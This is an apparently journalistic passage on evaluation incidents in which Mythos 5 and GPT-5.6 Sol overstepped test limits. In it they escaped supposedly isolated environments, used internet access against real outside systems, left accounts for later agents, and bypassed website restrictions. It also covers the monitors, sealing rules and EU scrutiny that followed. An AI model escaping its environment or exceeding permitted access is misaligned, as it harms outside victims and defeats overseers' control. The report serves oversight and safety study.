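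Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs and took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 1 of its 35 runs and took the other two. The comparison is rough because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. Still, the AISI case is evidence that wrongly promised isolation was not the only cause of Mythos 5's behaviour. A fault in AISI's prompts had made some runs look impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed.

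AISI knew the models could reach the internet but assumed they would use it only for the task. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because this seemed unnecessary for models with safety training. AISI noticed the problem much sooner than Anthropic did. The activity began on July 25, and on July 28 a general security alarm flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI points out that a monitor built for the test could have intervened even earlier.

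### New barriers and a regulator's questions

By the end of August, Anthropic had added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This deals with the original dilemma fairly well, because a model can still attack its fictional target while the classifier checks for escapes. In Anthropic's tests, the new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents.

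Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. Testers should seal the environment by default and verify the seal before every evaluation. They should have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution. They also have to state which systems are off limits and monitor each run as it happens.

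Stating the limits at the start of a long run may not be enough. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the limits just before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The runs in the incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction given at the start could become much less effective, and the monitor has to enforce it.

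In October, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites, both in tests and in internal use. In the earlier exercises, Anthropic had wrongly assumed that the model had no internet access. Suspending access makes this true for internal evaluations, so they no longer rely on the model to respect a website's limits. AISI still permits internet access, but its staff now have to justify any connection, and it is building controls that allow only particular kinds of access.

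Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also calls the incidents the first enforcement test of the European Union's AI rules. By mid-October, the EU's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the law applies. Some argue that its research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the law would not cover the stage at which developers run their least understood models with the fewest safeguards. As of December 6, the European Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

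### An untested wall

Anthropic meant the exercises to be safe by absence. But by default the models would keep attacking whatever they could reach, because no software was in place to approve or stop their actions.

One wrong network setting made the tests unsafe. At OpenAI, one unknown software flaw did the same. AISI's test became unsafe when a model used its permitted connection in a way nobody had intended, without any technical fault.

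An open connection is easy to miss because the exercise runs normally with or without it. Anthropic and Irregular missed it for months, and the two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions either. But testers could have found the fault in minutes by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment.

Anthropic could not have run the tests with the cyber classifiers on. Real isolation is a smaller sacrifice, but it makes a test less realistic because actual attackers have internet access. Training a model to hold back can also make it less useful, or seem to. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with practice at accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. The company released the other version, which its employees found much more usable. It now thinks that leaving out this training was a mistake and probably helped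 to make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.
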